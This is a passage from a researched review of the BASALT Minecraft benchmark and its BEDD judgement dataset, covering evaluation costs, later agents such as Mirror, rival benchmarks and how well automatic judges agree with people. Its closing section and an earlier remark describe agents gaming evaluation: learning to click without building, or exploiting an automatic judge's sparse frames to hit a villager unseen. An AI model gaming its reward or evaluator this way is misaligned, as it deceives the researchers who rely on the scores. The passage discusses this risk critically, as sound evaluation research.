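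The stored comparisons make evaluating a new agent much cheaper than running a contest. Each of the 17 players took part in 359 comparisons on average. At the 2022 cost of about $4.87 per comparison, the same number for a new agent would cost roughly $1,750 and take judges 32 hours. A researcher might afford that once, at the end of a project, but not for every version they want to try. Milani and colleagues therefore recommend automatic evaluation during development, and they include the diamond-shovel task, which has a reward, for quick tests.

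They also suggest some simple warning signs. People building a house click the right mouse button around 180 times, mostly to place blocks, so an agent that hardly ever clicks is probably not building. The researchers warn against using such counts to train an agent, since the agent could easily learn to click without building anything.

### What the judges preferred

Researchers could use the detailed answers to estimate how much task success, human-likeness and harm each influence a judge's overall choice. Milani and colleagues left this to later users of the data. They compared six players on each factor separately, using 394 of the comparisons. No learned agent did better than the human players on any factor.

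This is only indirect evidence of what judges care about. The researchers expect an agent acting at random to do well on avoiding harm and badly on everything else. That agent came last overall, so judges evidently did not prefer a player just for leaving the village alone. They may still have marked down a capable agent that damaged the village. Human-likeness is even harder to separate from success, because the two human players were best at both. Regressing the overall choice on the detailed answers could help separate them, at least among agents of similar ability.

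The researchers also used a program to classify the judges' explanations as positive or negative. It classed 79 per cent of the explanations for FindCave as positive and 57 per cent of those for the animal pen. But it also classed 63 per cent as positive in comparisons that included the random agent, so these figures are weak evidence of how good the agents were.

### Later use of the tasks

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls BASALT a good benchmark for such methods, but much of the later work came from former contestants. UniTeam's members continued to test their retrieval agent on FindCave, and Ishida developed voggite further in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*. Milani and colleagues had hoped that others would train reward models on the judgements, but no one appears to have published an example.

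Ryu and colleagues made the main recent use of BASALT in October 2026, when they introduced Mirror, an agent that learns from videos without a record of which keys the players pressed. Its video model trains first on general Minecraft play and then on the BASALT recordings of one task. Given the recent screen images, the model generates the next 1.6 seconds of video, showing what a person might do. A second network then infers which actions would produce that video.

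The second network starts with random guesses and learns from their results. If the agent takes action $a_t$ and the next image is $o_{t+1}$, it has a correct example of what that action does, even if the video model had planned something else. Training raises the probability of the action the agent actually took, given the images before and after it:

$$\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, o_{t+1})$$

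During play, the planned image replaces $o_{t+1}$. Ryu and colleagues also add random variation to the actions. For example, an agent may have climbed a hill but not learned to empty its bucket. The video model keeps generating images of flowing water until a random click empties the bucket, and the network can then learn what the click did. An agent exploring entirely at random would first have to climb the hill by luck. Mirror practised for five hours of game time, or 360,000 frames, without any reward.

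Ryu and colleagues tested it in BEDD's eleven worlds against earlier BASALT agents and newer ones that follow instructions, including the agent from *JARVIS-VLA* (2025). An agent passed FindCave if it entered a cave or ravine, and MakeWaterfall if it emptied its bucket and had the waterfall in view at the end. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
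|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Mirror, also trained on players' recorded actions | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror | 82 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| UniTeam | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| STEVE-1, GROOT and OpenHA (each) | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GoUp (partly scripted) | 36 | 36 | 18 | 91 |
| VPT clone | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents' percentages fit one attempt per world, so 82 per cent is nine caves in eleven attempts and UniTeam's 64 per cent is seven, a difference that could easily be luck. Mirror's four waterfalls are more convincing, because no other learned agent made one that counted. However, the criteria were lenient towards Mirror in one respect. It did not have to press Escape in the waterfall task, because running out of time while facing the waterfall also counted as taking the picture.

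For the agents that also competed in 2022, these success rates agree well with the human judges' rankings. In FindCave, UniTeam ranked first and GoUp second on both measures, with KAIROS and the clone behind them. GoUp ranked first on both measures in the other three tasks. A simple success check is enough to rank agents as long as most of them fail outright.

The two measures differ more when an agent succeeds. GoUp's houses passed in 91 per cent of attempts, close to the 100 per cent for human players, but the 2022 judges rated them well below the human players' houses. Judges can consider a house's appearance and location, which a pass mark leaves out. These qualities are the main thing BASALT can measure that a scored task cannot, and they will matter more as agents improve.

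### What Minecraft researchers use instead

The closest replacement is the benchmark in *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2025). *MCU* argues that nearly every Minecraft agent has its own set of test tasks, and that BEDD is hard to use on a large scale because it relies on human ratings. The benchmark has 3,452 short tasks, such as mining stone or decorating a cave, which researchers can combine into longer ones. The language model GPT-4o sets up the world for each task, for example by placing a sheep for the agent to hunt.

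GPT-4o also judges the result. It writes criteria for six aspects of the performance: progress, control, use of materials, efficiency, correcting errors and creativity. It then looks at every 30th frame and scores each aspect on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. On the task of building a waterfall, the best of four agents scored only 0.25 for progress.

Other benchmarks avoid judging by choosing goals that are easy to verify. *MineEvolve* (2026) reports success rates on 70 MCU tasks, which range from making wooden tools to making armour. Besides the screen image, its agents receive information about the state of the game, which BEDD's rules forbid. The four Gemini agents in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* also had an easily verified goal, killing the dragon. Researchers have also tested other abilities. *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025)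 tests how well language models work together, and *MineAnyBuild* has 4,000 tasks in which a model must produce a building plan.

Public voting is another way to judge quality. Digital Watch's *AI models compete in Minecraft building contests* describes MC-Bench, a website by school student Adi Singh. Language models write code that builds a structure, and visitors vote for the better of two structures without knowing which model made each. Votes cost almost nothing, but MC-Bench has less control over who votes than BASALT had over its judges, who were paid and tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites studies suggesting that dishonest voters can inflate a model's rank on Chatbot Arena, a similar site for chatbots. MC-Bench judges only the finished building, so it does not test whether an agent can find a place to build or place the blocks itself.

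### How far automatic judges agree with people

Zheng and colleagues had 20 experienced players assess videos of 60 tasks. MCU's headline figure is 91.5 per cent alignment between its judge and these players, but this is an average of F1 scores, which combine how often the judge's picks are right with how many of the right picks it finds. For task progress, the aspect closest to success, the F1 score was 84. This score ranged from 100 for survival and exploration to 62 for crafting, where small details on the screen matter.

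The researchers calculated these scores from 236 pairs in which the players had picked a winner, leaving out ties and pairs where both attempts were bad. BASALT's judges often called a draw, so the MCU scores do not measure how the automatic judge would handle a large share of BASALT's comparisons.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o and people scored single videos. The model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. The correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.78 for progress and 0.63 for creativity, compared with 0.83 and 0.69 between two people. Zheng and colleagues also found that people cost 8.1 times as much as the automatic judge. If that ratio held for BASALT, rating a new agent would cost about $215 instead of $1,750.

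Newer studies of other games and of web agents give a mixed picture:

- *PlaySuite* (2026) had six people rate progress in 60 videos of small independent games on a five-level scale. Two people were within one level of each other 93 per cent of the time, and the model Qwen3.5-9B was within one level of a person 90 per cent of the time. Gemma 4, a model with more than three times as many parameters, managed only 77 per cent.
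- *SWE-Game* (2026) tested games that AI models had programmed. A model watching videos caught about 75 per cent of the faults, while programs that ran the game caught 94 per cent. On visual quality, however, a model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with people's.
- *BrowserArena* (2025) is closest to BASALT in format, since the judge compares two agents and may call a tie. GPT-4o agreed with people on 68 per cent of 25 web tasks when it had both images and a written log of each agent's actions. With images alone, it agreed on 48 per cent and reported more confidence.

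*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025) adds that some models give much higher scores than others. Comparing two videos, as BASALT does, removes this problem if the judge is equally generous to both.

These results suggest splitting the evaluation between a program and a model. The program could read the game's internal state to check whether two cows are inside a closed fence, and the model could judge whether the pen looks right. BASALT bars agents from reading that state, but an evaluator could use it without helping the agent. BEDD's judgements would be a good test of such a system because they include draws and explanations.

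### Hand-coding, changing ratings and gaming

The success rates in the table are a strong argument against BASALT as a test of learning. GoUp's scripts built a house in 91 per cent of attempts, while no learned agent built one. With only four tasks, all known in advance, a team can do well by writing a script for each. A reader of *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, the 2021 announcement, wrote that the loose rules would not matter if the task were to follow arbitrary instructions, since nobody could script them all. MCU, with its thousands of tasks, comes closer to this. For BASALT, the best available answer is to label scripted results clearly, as Ryu and colleagues did.

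Publishing the test worlds gives developers another way to use scripts. They could tune an agent to those eleven worlds, and BEDD does not retrain agents to detect this. New worlds would prevent it, but judges compare agents in the same world, so someone would have to rerun all the old agents.

BEDD deals better with the problem that ratings depend on which agents take part. The random agent and the two people can serve as fixed points:

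$$\text{relative score} = \frac{x - x_{\text{random}}}{x_{\text{people}} - x_{\text{random}}}$$

In the waterfall task, GoUp scored 1.21, compared with −1.29 for random play and an average of 2.18 for human players, which gives it a relative score of 0.72. The VPT clone's relative score is 0.31. Normalizing the scores with a different average or spread would not change these relative scores. Later judges may have different standards, but the old videos still exist, so researchers can ask the new judges to compare some of the old pairs again.

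Agents gaming the evaluation is a greater danger with automatic judges than with human ones. People can be fooled too, but an agent gets few chances to learn how when each human judgement costs almost $5. MCU's software lets researchers use the automatic scores as a reward for reinforcement learning, which can call on the judge as often as the budget allows. The judge then takes the place of the hand-written reward function that BASALT set out to avoid, and the agent may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. For instance, the judge receives only one frame every 1.5 seconds, so it could miss an agent hitting a villager.

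This risk is much smaller if researchers use the automatic judge only to compare finished agents, or leave the final comparison to people, as BEDD requires. Nobody seems to have trained a Minecraft agent on a model's judgements and then asked people whether it had really improved. Ryu and colleagues also did without human judges, but Mirror never trained on their success criteria, so it could not have learned to exploit them.
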